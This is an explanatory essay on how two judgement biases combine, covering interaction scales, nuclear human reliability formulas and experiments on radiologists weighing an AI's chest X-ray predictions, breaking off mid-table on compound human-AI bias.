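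The independent-causes rule suits biases that cause errors in different ways. For example, a radiologist might overlook a tumour because the software did not mark it, or might see the tumour but grade it too low because of an early impression. Either mistake alone would make the assessment wrong. The strongest-decides rule suits cases where one bias is so strong that the other has no further effect. It also suits cases where two measurements capture the same bias under different names, as may have happened with anchoring and automation bias in the experiment on pathologists.

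If the joint rate is above 40 percent, the two biases together must spoil some cases that neither would spoil alone. For example, a radiologist's estimate might cross the recall cut-off only when both biases push it upwards. At least 9 in 100 cases must be of this kind if the joint rate is 49 percent, and at least 20 in 100 if it is 60 percent.

Risk ratios multiply when an error has to get past two safeguards and each bias weakens one of them. Suppose a wrong suggestion leads to a wrong decision only if the radiologist misses the problem at first, which happens 40 percent of the time, and then misses it again in a final check, which happens in 25 percent of those cases. The error rate is 0.4 × 0.25, or 10 percent. If bias A doubles the first figure to 80 percent and bias B triples the second to 75 percent, the error rate is 20 percent with A, 30 percent with B and 60 percent with both. The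 rule fails at higher rates. If each bias alone raised errors from 10 to 40 percent, multiplication would predict a joint rate of 160 percent.

The log-odds rule always predicts a probability between 0 and 100 percent. It fits a person who weighs the evidence for and against each answer, when each bias adds a fixed weight to the wrong side. Rastogi and colleagues based their model of anchoring on this idea, and economists have fitted a log-odds model to radiologists' judgements. Under this rule, a given bias adds the most errors when the evidence is finely balanced and the fewest when it is overwhelming. The bell curve of signal detection theory works in much the same way, and adding the two biases on that scale predicts 47 percent.

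These assumptions apply to individual cases, but the hospital has only averages. Suppose half of its cases are so easy that nobody gets them wrong. The error rates in the hard half must then be 20 percent with no bias, 40 percent with bias A and 60 percent with bias B. If the log-odds rule holds exactly for the hard cases, both biases together produce an error rate of 80 percent in those cases, or 40 percent over all cases. A researcher who applied the rule to the averages would predict 49 percent and would wrongly reject the rule after observing 40 percent. It is safer to sort cases by difficulty and apply the rule within each group.

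When errors are rare, the five rules give only three distinct predictions. Suppose the error rate is 1 percent with neither bias, 2 percent with one bias alone and 3 percent with the other alone. For both biases together, addition and independent causes predict about 4 percent, multiplication and log-odds predict about 6 percent, and the strongest-bias rule predicts 3 percent.

### An interaction on one scale and none on another

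To find out which rule is right, someone has to measure the joint rate. The usual experiment is a two-by-two design, in which one group works with neither bias at work, one with bias A, one with bias B and one with both. If pAB is the error rate with both, then

interaction contrast = pAB − pA − pB + p0

The interaction contrast is the effect of bias B when bias A is present, minus its effect when bias A is absent. If the contrast is zero, the two biases together change the error rate by the sum of their separate effects. The contrast combines the sampling error of four rates, so measuring it takes many more participants than measuring one bias.

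Suppose the joint rate turns out to be 49 percent (more exactly, 27 in 55). The interaction contrast is 49 − 20 − 30 + 10, or 9 percentage points. But researchers can also express the effect of bias B in other ways:

| How the effect of bias B is expressed | Without bias A | With bias A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in error rate | +20 points | +29 points | Positive |
| Share of otherwise right decisions spoiled | 22% | 36% | Positive |
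| Change in odds of error | × 3.86 | × 3.86 | None |
| Risk ratio | × 3 | × 2.45 | Negative |

One researcher could report from the same four numbers that the biases amplify each other, another that they do not interact, and a third that each partly weakens the other.

Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) illustrated it with an invented memory experiment. People try to recall something after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions, and the share of right answers drops further in one condition than in the other. The theory is about the quality of the information stored in memory, which nobody can observe. Researchers usually know only that better information produces more right answers, not how many more, so the larger drop doesn't show that people forget faster in that condition.

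Loftus drew four curves that could link the quality of information to the share of correct answers. Two preserved the interaction. With the third, forgetting was equally fast in both conditions, and with the fourth, it was slower in the condition where it had seemed faster.

Some interactions remain under any change of scale that keeps the results in the same order. Loftus showed that these are the crossover interactions, in which the direction of one factor's effect depends on the other factor. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues later called these interactions nonremovable and all others removable.

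In the hospital example, suppose the joint error rate were 25 percent. Bias A would then raise errors from 10 to 20 percent on its own, but lower them from 30 to 25 percent when bias B was present. No rescaling can make a rise and a fall equal. Researchers need to check both biases, because B raises errors with or without A, and someone who looked only at B would miss the reversal.

Any joint rate above 30 percent, by contrast, is compatible with addition on some scale. At exactly 30 percent, bias A has an effect on its own but none when bias B is also present, and no change of scale can alter that either. The interaction is therefore nonremovable if the strongest bias alone determines the joint rate, whereas each of the other four rules is equivalent to addition on some scale.

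Explanations had opposite effects with and without feedback, and this may be a real crossover. If so, the interaction does not depend on how performance is measured.

*Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) extends the argument to all three effects in a two-by-two design (the average effect of each factor and their interaction) and concludes that the smallest is always uninterpretable. With a joint error rate of 49 percent, bias A raises errors by 14.5 points on average and bias B by 24.5. The interaction in comparable units is half the contrast, or 4.5 points, so it is the effect that can't be interpreted.

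An S-shaped curve between the hidden quantity and the error rate, such as one based on log-odds or a bell curve, is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so it can stretch or shrink a difference depending on where the difference falls. Knowing only that the curve is S-shaped therefore does not help, but a researcher who knows the exact curve can convert the rates and analyse the converted figures instead.

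Larger experiments can also rule out addition even when there is no crossover. Loftus describes a test called double cancellation, which needs at least three levels of each factor. The percentages below come from his example, relabelled as error rates for two biases, each at three strengths.

| | Bias A weak | Bias A medium | Bias A strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias B strong | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Bias B medium | 45% | 50% | 65% |
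| Bias B weak | 10% | 35% | 55% |

If the biases add on some scale, each cell's position on that scale is the sum of a value for A and a value for B. Two comparisons from the table then give:

- B strong + A medium is greater than B medium + A strong, because 70 is more than 65.
- B medium + A weak is greater than B weak + A medium, because 45 is more than 35.

Adding the two lines and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides gives the result that B strong + A weak must be greater than B weak + A strong. But the table has 50 percent for B strong with A weak and 55 percent for B weak with A strong, so these biases don't add on any scale. The data would have passed this test if the bottom right cell had been 40 percent.

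A hospital cares about the errors themselves. Loftus argued that a response probability is interesting only for what it reveals about a theory, which is fair for memory research but too narrow for a hospital. When the joint error rate is 49 percent, removing bias A prevents 10 errors in every 100 cases if bias B is absent and 19 if it is present. That difference should influence where the hospital directs its effort, even if the biases are exactly additive in log-odds.

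Researchers can use any scale for prediction if the effects add consistently on it, but they have to choose the scale before seeing the joint rate. Someone who sees a joint rate of 49 percent and then chooses log-odds has described the result without predicting it. There is reason to place some trust in the rule only if it also predicts the joint rate for other biases, other people or other cases.

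### What nuclear engineers do

Engineers have faced a similar problem for decades in human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely a person is to fail at a task, such as diagnosing a fault from the control room of a nuclear power plant. Its best-known early method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), whose handbook the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1983. An analyst starts with a basic error probability for the task and multiplies it by performance-shaping factors, numbers that represent conditions such as stress.

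A simpler method from 2005, SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Human Reliability Analysis), has eight factors: available time, stress, experience and training, complexity, ergonomics, procedures, fitness for duty, and work processes. Its formula is the risk-ratio rule:

error probability = basic error probability × factor 1 × factor 2 × … × factor 8

Suppose the basic probability of a wrong diagnosis is 1 percent, stress doubles it and complexity multiplies it by 5. The estimate is 10 percent. If the factors are instead 5 for stress, 5 for complexity and 10 for inexperience, their product is 250 and the estimate is an impossible 250 percent. SPAR-H has a correction for cases with several unfavourable factors, where M is the product of the factors:

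adjusted probability = basic probability × M / (basic probability × (M − 1) + 1)

The result is 2.5 / 3.49, or 72 percent. Multiplying the basic odds of 1 to 99 by 250 gives exactly the same answer, so the correction replaces the risk-ratio rule with the log-odds rule.

#### When one error makes another more likely

THERP also adjusts for dependence between errors. If one person has made a mistake, a colleague who checks the work may be more likely to make it too. The NRC handbook sets out five levels of dependence, from zero to complete. Each level has a formula for the probability of a second error given the first, where N is the probability of the second error on its own.

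| Dependence | Probability of the second error | If N is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 14.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 23% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 55% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% |

The same idea could apply to a radiologist who checks an AI's work. In the British eye-tracking experiment, readers' median miss rate on cancers that the AI missed rose from 29 percent without AI to 61 percent with it. Starting from 29 percent, THERP's formulas give 64.5 percent for high dependence and 39 percent for moderate dependence. The high-dependence figure is close to the observed 61 percent, but the experiment had only ten readers, and an analyst would have had to choose the level of dependence beforehand, largely by judgement.

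This adjustment covers errors that follow one another, but not overlap between the factors behind a single error. Under the NRC guidance for SPAR-H, the analyst applies it as a separate step after multiplying the factors together. Stress and complexity may well influence each other, but SPAR-H multiplies them as though they did not. The Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method, from the 1990s, allows for some of these links. For instance, if at least four of five related conditions make performance worse, the analyst also adjusts the rating for working conditions toward worse performance.

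#### How well founded the formulas are

In *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, a 2023 review for the NRC, Baweja, Coles and colleagues examined the main methods and interviewed eight of their developers and researchers. The interviewees generally acknowledged having no strong mathematical reason for their formulas, and most methods multiply the factors' effects because THERP did.

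An older method, the Success Likelihood Index Methodology, also multiplies the effects of separate factors on the error probability, although the review counts it as an exception because it adds ratings. Analysts rate each factor, weight the ratings and add them up. They then treat the total as a measure of the logarithm of the error probability, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers.

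The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA (Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment), uses two rules. It treats poor information, task complexity and unfamiliarity as independent causes of failure, then adjusts the result for up to 17 other factors by adding their effects. If the basic error rate is 10 percent and two of these other factors have weights of 2 and 3, the multiplier is 1 + (2 − 1) + (3 − 1) = 4. The predicted error rate is then 40 percent, whereas SPAR-H's basic formula would give 60 percent.

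The experiments that Baweja and colleagues reviewed mostly support adding the separate effects. Studies of combined stresses such as heat and noise rarely found more harm than the sum of the separate effects, and two studies of job performance found no interaction between ability and conscientiousness. The developer of one method mentioned signs that noise cancels some of the effects of sleep deprivation. Another developer recalled data in which several factors together did more harm than addition would predict.

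Loftus's warning also applies here. Effects that add on a scale of job performance do not necessarily add as error probabilities, so these studies do not show which rule the engineers should use. Baweja and colleagues suggest that adding effects is appropriate when factors are independent and that multiplying them may be appropriate when they are not. But SPAR-H multiplies its factors because it treats them as independent, and both formulas can represent independence, each on a different scale.

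Some direct evidence supports a multiplying method, SPAR-H. In *Optimization of Performance Shaping Factor in SPAR-H Method for Nuclear Power Plant*, Zhuo, Qiu and colleagues (2025) revised the method's factors and multipliers, compared its estimates with empirical data and reported fairly good validity. This supports the revised method as a whole, but it is weaker evidence for multiplication, because well-chosen multipliers can compensate for a poor combination rule in the situations used to check them. SPAR-H's documentation also did not clearly explain where its multipliers came from, so Boring and Blackman set out to do so.

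The most common objection to these methods is that the factors are not independent, and all but one of the interviewees agreed. *Performance shaping factor dependency assessment*, a study of aviation accident reports, found 16 combinations in which one factor acted partly through another, and classified eight of them as large enough to matter in practice. If poor training causes errors partly by raising stress, multiplying by one number for training and another for stress counts some of the harm twice.

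The developers replied that the links are too complex to model and that rough numbers are often good enough. An assessment of a whole plant already allows for wide uncertainty, and many human errors contribute little to the overall risk. This defence is reasonable if the aim is to find the most dangerous tasks, but it is less help to a hospital that must estimate whether an error rate will be closer to 40 or 60 percent.

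Developers similarly treated probabilities above 100 percent as a sign that a task needs attention. Adding effects can also produce such probabilities. Baweja and colleagues tested IDHEAS-ECA on deliberately severe scenarios, with 3,671 for each of five types of failure. The share of scenarios with a result above 100 percent ranged from 2 percent for failures of team coordination to 86 percent for failures of understanding, and the highest result was about 4,800 percent. They recommend passing the results through an S-shaped curve that preserves their order and keeps them below 100 percent.

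A more detailed model would not obviously help. *How Many Performance Shaping Factors are Necessary for Human Reliability Analysis?* notes that methods range from a single factor to 50 or more, and that it is unclear whether the longer lists have improved the analysis. Eight factors form 28 pairs that could interact, and 20 factors form 190. Another way to add detail is to split a task into steps, but Herberger and Boring warn that SPAR-H's estimates for whole tasks do not necessarily apply to subtasks. Similarly, an error rate for a complete reading of a mammogram may be a poor guide to the error rates for spotting a tumour and grading it.

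Some developers also defended multiplication as cautious because it tends to predict more errors than addition. It does when every factor makes errors more likely, but it can predict fewer when one factor makes them less likely. Suppose the error rate is 10 percent, and one factor alone would cut it to 1 percent while another alone would raise it to 30 percent. Multiplication then predicts a joint rate of 3 percent and addition predicts 21 percent, so addition is the more cautious rule in this case.

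## What happens when two biases pull in opposite directions?

Two biases that push a judgement in opposite directions may cancel each other out. For example, a radiologist who distrusts software will move their estimate too little towards an AI's prediction. If the same radiologist forgets that the AI examined the same X-ray they did, they will count some of the evidence twice and move their estimate too far. A hospital that checks only average accuracy could miss both errors.

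*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports this combination in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients in Stanford University's health system. They saw the X-rays either alone or with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history (such as the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results), or both. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and gave a probability for each condition. It had no access to clinical histories.

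The radiologists gave their own probability for each condition and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad conditions, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (a problem in the heart or the centre of the chest). Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists to assess every patient. A condition counted as present if the five experts' average probability was above 50 percent.

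### Gains and losses that offset each other

By the experts' standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. (When the researchers instead used the radiologists' own unaided readings as the standard, the AI was more accurate than only 43 to 48 percent of them, though that standard favours the radiologists.) A simple formula that combined the AI's predictions with the radiologists' unaided ones would have been more accurate than 86 percent of them, so using both could have improved accuracy.

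When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, the average distance between their probabilities and the AI's fell from about 21 to 17 percentage points. But their average error, the distance between their probability and the experts' verdict of 0 or 100, hardly changed. It was 22.6 points with the X-ray alone. Seeing the AI's predictions raised it by 0.3 points, which could easily be chance, and seeing the clinical history lowered it by 0.9.

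Large effects on individual cases can average out to nearly zero. The AI's advice made the radiologists more accurate when the AI put the probability of a condition below 20 percent, but less accurate when it gave a middling probability. The advice also improved the accuracy of radiologists who had been unsure on their own and reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that a condition was absent. This second comparison has the same weakness as the experiment on pathologists, because extreme estimates may become less extreme on another reading even without advice.

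The measure of error can also score an estimate that is too low as better than an accurate one. If a patient has a 10 percent chance of a condition, an estimate of 10 percent has an average error of 18 points, while an estimate of zero has an average error of 10. Advice that rightly raises a low estimate can therefore look harmful. This flaw is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because middling predictions also led to more wrong decisions about treatment and follow-up.

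A person who combined evidence perfectly could ignore any advice that added nothing, so advice would not worsen their decisions on average for any range of predictions. These radiologists must have used the advice badly in at least some cases.

### Weighing the AI's evidence against one's own

To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues adapted a formula that the economist David Grether proposed in 1980:

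final log-odds = b × (the AI's evidence) + d × (own log-odds)

"Own log-odds" are the log-odds of the probability the radiologist would give without the AI, so they already include how common the condition is. The AI's evidence is the logarithm of a ratio: how often the AI makes a given prediction for patients who have the condition, divided by how often it makes that prediction for patients who don't. A positive value favours disease and a negative value favours health. Taking logarithms of the model that Rastogi and colleagues used for anchoring turns its exponents into multipliers and gives a formula very similar to this one.

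As in that model, weights of 1 are correct as long as the radiologist also values the AI's evidence correctly. Automation neglect means b is below d, and automation bias means b is above d.

Signal-dependence neglect affects the value a person assigns to the evidence rather than the weight they give it. Suppose the AI bases its prediction on four features of an X-ray, and the radiologist has already noticed three of them. Each feature is independent evidence for disease, worth 0.5 in log-odds. The prediction is worth 2.0 to someone who has seen none of the features, but 0.5 to this radiologist, because only one feature is new. A radiologist with signal-dependence neglect values it at 2.0.

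#### Why discounting alone does no harm

Automation neglect on its own leads people to ignore some good advice, but if d is 1, the advice they do follow never makes their decisions worse. Suppose a radiologist recommends follow-up whenever their log-odds of disease reach some cut-off. They are below it without the AI, and reach it when they add the AI's discounted evidence. That evidence must favour disease, because it raised their log-odds. At full weight it would have raised them further, so someone who weighs everything correctly would also recommend follow-up. The same argument works in reverse for a radiologist who drops a follow-up.

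This guarantee depends on d being exactly 1. Suppose the radiologist's own log-odds are 1.0, the cut-off is 0.9 and the AI's prediction contains no information. If d is 0.88, seeing the prediction lowers the radiologist's log-odds to 0.88, and they drop a follow-up that the evidence still supports.

Automation bias can do harm even when d is 1, because the radiologist may overshoot the cut-off. Signal-dependence neglect can do harm at any positive values of b and d. It can make the radiologist overshoot or move in the wrong direction.

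### Two invented patients

The examples below use a b of 0.26, the researchers' main estimate, and a d of 1. For Patient 1, the radiologist's own log-odds are 1.0, a probability of 73 percent. The AI used the four features described above, so its evidence is worth 0.5 but appears to be worth 2.0.

| Patient 1 | Calculation | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 + 0.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
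| Automation neglect only | 1.0 + 0.26 × 0.5 | 1.13 | 76% |
| Signal-dependence neglect only | 1.0 + 2.0 | 3.0 | 95% |
| Both biases | 1.0 + 0.26 × 2.0 | 1.52 | 82% |

The radiologist with both biases gets almost exactly the right answer, but a researcher who added the two separately measured effects would not expect this. Automation neglect alone lowers the log-odds by 0.37, and signal-dependence neglect alone raises them by 1.5. Adding both changes to the correct log-odds of 1.5 gives 1.5 − 0.37 + 1.5 = 2.63, or a probability of 93 percent.

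Addition fails because automation neglect removes 74 percent of the evidence the radiologist believes the AI has supplied, rather than a fixed amount. This removes 0.37 when the radiologist values the evidence at 0.5, but 1.48 when they value it at 2.0. So the log-odds rule can fail even when people reason in log-odds, because one bias changes the size of the other's effect. A rule that follows the order of events does work here. It first calculates how much evidence the radiologist thinks there is, then applies the discount.

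A bias that reduces accuracy on its own can improve it when combined with an opposing bias. Automation neglect alone creates an error of 0.37, but in a radiologist who also has signal-dependence neglect, it cuts the error from 1.5 to 0.02. This is a crossover interaction, so no change of scale will remove it. If a hospital's training course persuaded this radiologist to trust the AI fully but did nothing about the double counting, their estimate would rise from 82 to 95 percent and become less accurate.

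Patient 2 shows the limits of this cancellation. The AI again uses four features, each now worth 0.4 in log-odds. The three the radiologist has already noticed favour disease, and the one they missed favours health. If all four counted as new evidence, the AI's output would be worth 1.2 − 0.4 = +0.8. But only the missed feature is new, and it is worth −0.4. The radiologist's own log-odds are −1.0, a 27 percent probability of disease, because the clinical history is reassuring and the condition is rare.

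| Patient 2 | Calculation | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | −1.0 − 0.4 | −1.4 | 20% |
| Automation neglect only | −1.0 − 0.26 × 0.4 | −1.10 | 25% |
| Signal-dependence neglect only | −1.0 + 0.8 | −0.2 | 45% |
| Both biases | −1.0 + 0.26 × 0.8 | −0.79 | 31% |

The AI's prediction should lower the radiologist's estimate, but it raises it instead. Automation neglect makes the mistake smaller, since the estimate rises to 31 percent rather than 45. But no positive value of b can make the estimate fall, so this radiologist would have done better without the AI. If the cut-off for follow-up is 30 percent, the AI's prediction leads the radiologist to replace a right decision with a wrong one. Adding the two separate changes gives 52 percent, which is again misleading.

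Predictions in the middle range could easily cause this kind of mistake. If 15 percent of patients have a condition and the AI gives a probability of 28 percent, the prediction is worth about +0.8 to someone who knows only how common the condition is. But a radiologist who has seen a suspicious shadow might have expected the AI to give 40 percent, in which case 28 percent is evidence against the condition. In the experiment, when the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 percent, radiologists on average gave higher probabilities with the AI than without it. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have given lower ones.

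The two errors cancel only if b equals the share of the AI's evidence that is new. For Patient 1, that share is 0.5 out of 2.0, or 0.25, which is almost the same as b. For Patient 2, the matching value would be −0.5. A radiologist who discounts every prediction by the same proportion will be about right for some patients and wrong for others, even if the errors balance overall.

### Fitting the model to real radiologists

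To estimate b and d, the researchers needed radiologists who had read the same patient both with and without the AI. Of the 227 radiologists, 68 had done so. Thirty-three of them, who worked for a hospital group in Vietnam, read 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The other 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. Together, the two groups supplied 11,420 pairs of probabilities.

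The researchers could not observe which features each radiologist had noticed, so they used the radiologist's unaided probabilities as a stand-in. They trained a machine-learning model to predict the experts' verdict from those probabilities and the AI's. They then subtracted the radiologist's log-odds from the model's prediction to estimate what the AI added. This method assumes that the unaided probabilities capture everything that the radiologist and the AI both detected in the X-ray. Otherwise, the estimated overlap will be wrong.

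They then compared three accounts of how radiologists value the AI's evidence:

| How radiologists value the AI's evidence | b | d | J-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| They ignore the overlap | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| They allow for the overlap | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
| They allow for the overlap and use what is known about the patient's other conditions | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

The J-statistic measures how strongly a model's remaining errors correlate with information that should be unrelated to them, so lower is better. Formal tests clearly favoured the account in which radiologists ignore the overlap. In all three, b is well below d, which indicates automation neglect.

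On average, radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. This is evidence against another possibility the researchers considered, that radiologists might raise their estimates in response to the AI but refuse to lower them, perhaps for fear of being sued over a missed diagnosis.

#### One bias changes the measured size of the other

The estimated size of the automation neglect varies a good deal, with b at 0.26 if radiologists ignore the overlap and 0.53 under the fullest account of how they might allow for it. The invented patients help explain this general difficulty. To find b, a researcher in effect divides how far a radiologist moved by how much evidence the AI supplied. For Patient 1, the radiologist with both biases moved by 0.52. Dividing by 2.0, which assumes the radiologist ignored the overlap, gives a b of 0.26, but dividing by 0.5,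 which assumes they allowed for it, gives 1.04, and the automation neglect disappears. For Patient 2, the radiologist moved by 0.21 in the wrong direction, so a researcher who assumed they had allowed for the overlap would calculate a b of −0.52.

The researchers repeated the analysis in several ways. The table compares the account in which radiologists ignore the overlap with the most complete account of how they might allow for it.

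| Analysis | b and d if they ignore the overlap | b and d if they allow for it |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.26 and 0.88 | 0.53 and 1.02 |
| All conditions with AI predictions | 0.26 and 1.07 | 0.60 and 1.01 |
| Whether the X-ray is abnormal at all | 0.24 and 0.89 | 0.12 and 1.10 |
| A different statistical method | 0.26 and 0.88 | −0.01 and 0.99 |
| Radiologists' own probabilities corrected for over- or under-confidence | 0.60 and 0.64 | 1.10 and 0.89 |

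The account with signal-dependence neglect fitted best in every row, so the evidence for that bias does not depend on one choice of method. The evidence on automation neglect is less stable. After the correction for over- and under-confidence, b is only just below d in the left-hand column, but in the right-hand column it is above d, which would mean automation bias. Depending on the method, a researcher could therefore report that the same radiologists trusted the AI far too little, about the right amount or slightly too much.

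Combining results from separate studies can give a wrong prediction if the studies rest on contradictory assumptions, even though each result may be a fair summary of its own study. For example, one study might estimate b at 0.53 on the assumption that radiologists allow for overlap, while another finds that they ignore it. Putting both results into the formula for Patient 1 gives 1.0 + 0.53 × 2.0 = 2.06, or 89 percent, instead of 82 percent.

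The value of b also doesn't explain why radiologists discount the AI. Agarwal and colleagues take no position on whether the radiologists reasoned badly or had a mistaken idea of how the AI works and reasoned well from it. A fact-checking experiment found another cause for weak responses to AI advice. In a survey after the radiology experiment, only 16 percent of participants described the AI as inaccurate, so open distrust probably isn't the full explanation.

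#### Predictions for three groups of cases

The model also predicts which cases the AI's advice should help. The researchers sorted the unaided readings into three groups by the face value of the AI's evidence, which ignores the overlap, and its real value, which allows for it. The table shows how the AI's predictions changed the radiologists' average error in percentage points. Negative figures are improvements. The bottom row weights each group by its share of readings.

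| Group | Share of readings | Observed | Predicted, both biases | Predicted, automation neglect only | Predicted, no bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, face value no larger than real value | 25.1% | −9.5 | −1.8 | −14.3 | −20.8 |
| Same direction, face value larger than real value | 52.4% | +3.2 | +0.1 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Opposite directions | 22.5% | +4.2 | +2.3 | −6.0 | −8.5 |
| All readings | 100% | +0.2 | +0.1 | −5.4 | −7.7 |

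Patient 1 would belong in the second row and Patient 2 in the third. A model with automation neglect alone predicts that advice helps in every group, consistent with the argument that discounting does no harm. Only the model with both biases predicts the harm that occurred where the two values have opposite signs.

The model is much worse at predicting the size of the effects. It predicts about a fifth of the observed improvement in the top row, about half of the harm in the third, and almost none of the harm in the second, which holds more than half of the readings. Yet its prediction for all readings together is within about 0.1 points of the observed average, because the errors in the separate groups largely cancel, just as the radiologists' gains and losses do. A model can therefore closely predict a hospital's average result and still be badly wrong about most of its patients.

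Rereading alone may again explain part of the gap in the top row, because the AI's evidence often has a high real value when the radiologist's unaided reading was far off.

The result also calls for caution because the researchers preregistered the experiment but not the procedure for estimating and comparing the models. They also judged the fit on the same experiment they used to estimate b and d. When they estimated the real value of the AI's evidence for a patient, they left that patient out of the training data, but they had no separate set of radiologists and patients for a final test because recruiting radiologists is expensive. The correct signs in the three groups are still informative because the researchers estimated a single b and d for all cases rather than fitting each group separately. These results show that two biases together can explain a pattern that automation neglect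 alone cannot, but they are not an out-of-sample prediction.

### How much the evidence overlaps

The balance between the two biases depends on how much of the AI's evidence the person already has. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical theory of this overlap, in which people and AI systems draw on a common pool of information sources. The overlap is the share of the AI's information that adds nothing to what the person knows. For the two invented patients, it is three-quarters.

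One way to analyze advice is to divide its effect into the value of what the AI adds to the person's knowledge and the loss from combining the advice with that knowledge badly. Advice does harm when the loss exceeds the value. An AI that is very accurate on its own may still add little, so its accuracy is a poor guide to its value as an adviser.

The bias in their model is correlation neglect, and its consequences depend on the overlap:

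- With low overlap, people benefit from the AI even if it is weak. As it improves, a point comes at which the AI does better alone.
- With intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes people's decisions worse, because the double counting costs more than the new information is worth. A better AI helps them, and a better one still should decide alone.
- With high overlap, a person with the AI's advice is never the best choice. The person should decide alone until the AI is good enough to replace them.

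Amin and colleagues show that the overlap stays roughly constant as an AI improves, provided that it keeps drawing on the same pool of sources. If a hospital bought a more capable system that read the same X-rays, the new system would be just as redundant, in proportion, as the old one.

Their theory does not include automation neglect, which would change the results. With an overlap of three-quarters, as for Patient 1, the discount roughly cancels the double counting. But if only one of the four features is familiar to the radiologist, the AI's evidence is worth 1.5 and the same discount moves the radiologist by only 0.52, so they lose about two-thirds of the benefit. The same two biases can therefore be nearly harmless in one hospital and harmful in another, and a researcher who wanted to use one hospital's b in another would have to measure the overlap again.

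### Do people really reason in log-odds?

All these calculations assume that the formula describes how people change their minds. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) ran a more demanding test of this formula in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*. (DGP stands for data-generating process, here the way the AI arrives at its advice.) They showed 377 people 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that the person in each was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's judgment, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. This produced 60,252 pairs of estimates.

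The researchers fitted the log-odds formula, with signal-dependence neglect and an extra term for a general leaning towards one answer, to 70 percent of the data and used it to predict the other 30 percent. They did this 100 times with different random splits. Two simpler kinds of formula made better predictions every time. One of them has a single adjustable number and works as follows:

- If the advice agrees with the side of 50 percent that the person already favours, the estimate stays the same.
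- If the advice disagrees, the person moves a fixed share of the way towards 50 percent. The best-fitting share was 56 percent.

This rule captured 91 percent of the predictable variation in people's revised estimates, compared with 42 percent for the log-odds formula.

The formula did worst with participants who were nearly certain. Among those who had put the chance of "over 21" at 10 percent or less, the average estimate rose from 2.5 to 31.8 percent when the AI disagreed. The AI said "over 21" for 82.5 percent of the people who were over 21 and 30 percent of those who were not, so that answer multiplies the odds by 2.75. Even at full weight, it would raise an estimate of 2.5 percent to only 6.6 percent, while the simple rule predicts 29 percent.

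When Kovach and colleagues fitted each participant separately, the formula still gave the best predictions for 38 percent of them, more than either of the two alternatives. The participants saw only a category, whereas the radiologists saw a percentage, and people may handle the two differently.

To check this, Kovach and colleagues reanalysed the radiologists' data and found suggestive signs of the same pattern: when the AI was fairly confident, radiologists changed their opinions most if it contradicted an extreme opinion of their own. The original analysis could easily have missed this because it treated every probability below 5 percent as 5 percent and every probability above 95 percent as 95 percent. It did test a more flexible, curved version of the formula, which made little difference near the point at which radiologists choose between follow-up and no follow-up. The formula may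 therefore be a reasonable approximation when radiologists are in doubt but a poor one when they are almost sure.

Kovach and colleagues also point out that signal-dependence neglect makes the formula testable. If researchers assume that people may hold any belief about how the AI's advice relates to what they have seen for themselves, the theory can explain any change between two estimates that are not 0 or 100 percent. To separate the two biases, researchers therefore need an independent measure of the overlap, such as the radiologists' unaided readings.

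### Deciding which cases get advice

If advice helps in some cases and harms in others, a hospital can try to show it only where it helps. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best policy for airspace opacity. For each level of the AI's prediction, they compared three options: the AI decides, the radiologist decides alone, or the radiologist decides with the AI's advice. They set the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis.

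If a missed diagnosis cost less than $100, the AI would decide almost every case. If it cost a great deal, radiologists would take part in 51 percent of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI did better alone when it was confident that the condition was absent, and radiologists did better alone when the AI was unsure, so combining them was rarely the best choice. If people combined evidence perfectly, the best policy would involve far more collaboration.

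This calculation uses the radiologists' observed results rather than b and d, so it does not depend on the log-odds formula. But it applies only to radiologists with the same biases. If a hospital trained its staff to trust the AI more without teaching them to allow for overlap, cases like Patient 2's would become more harmful, and the hospital would have to work out the policy again.

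## Does a biased AI make a person's own bias worse?

An AI can also be biased, meaning that it makes systematic errors. Diagnostic software trained mostly on patients from a dengue outbreak, for instance, will tend to diagnose dengue in people who have influenza. If its user already gives too little weight to how rare dengue is, the user and the software err in the same direction. In *Beyond Isolation*, von Felten (2025) calls the joint result a compound human-AI bias, a term that also covers biases that weaken each other.

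In a hypothetical example, a recruiter chooses 100 times between a man and a woman with equal qualifications. A recruiter with no bias picks the man 50 times when working alone and 60 times with an AI that favours men, so the AI leads to 10 more choices of the man. The table shows the possible outcomes when a biased recruiter uses the same AI.

| Outcome | Man chosen, recruiter alone | Man chosen, with the AI |
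|---|---|---|
| Copying: the AI has the same effect as on an unbiased recruiter | 55 | 65 |
| Reinforcement: the AI has a larger effect | 55 | More than 65 |
| Offsetting: the recruiter's own bias favours women | 45 | 55 |
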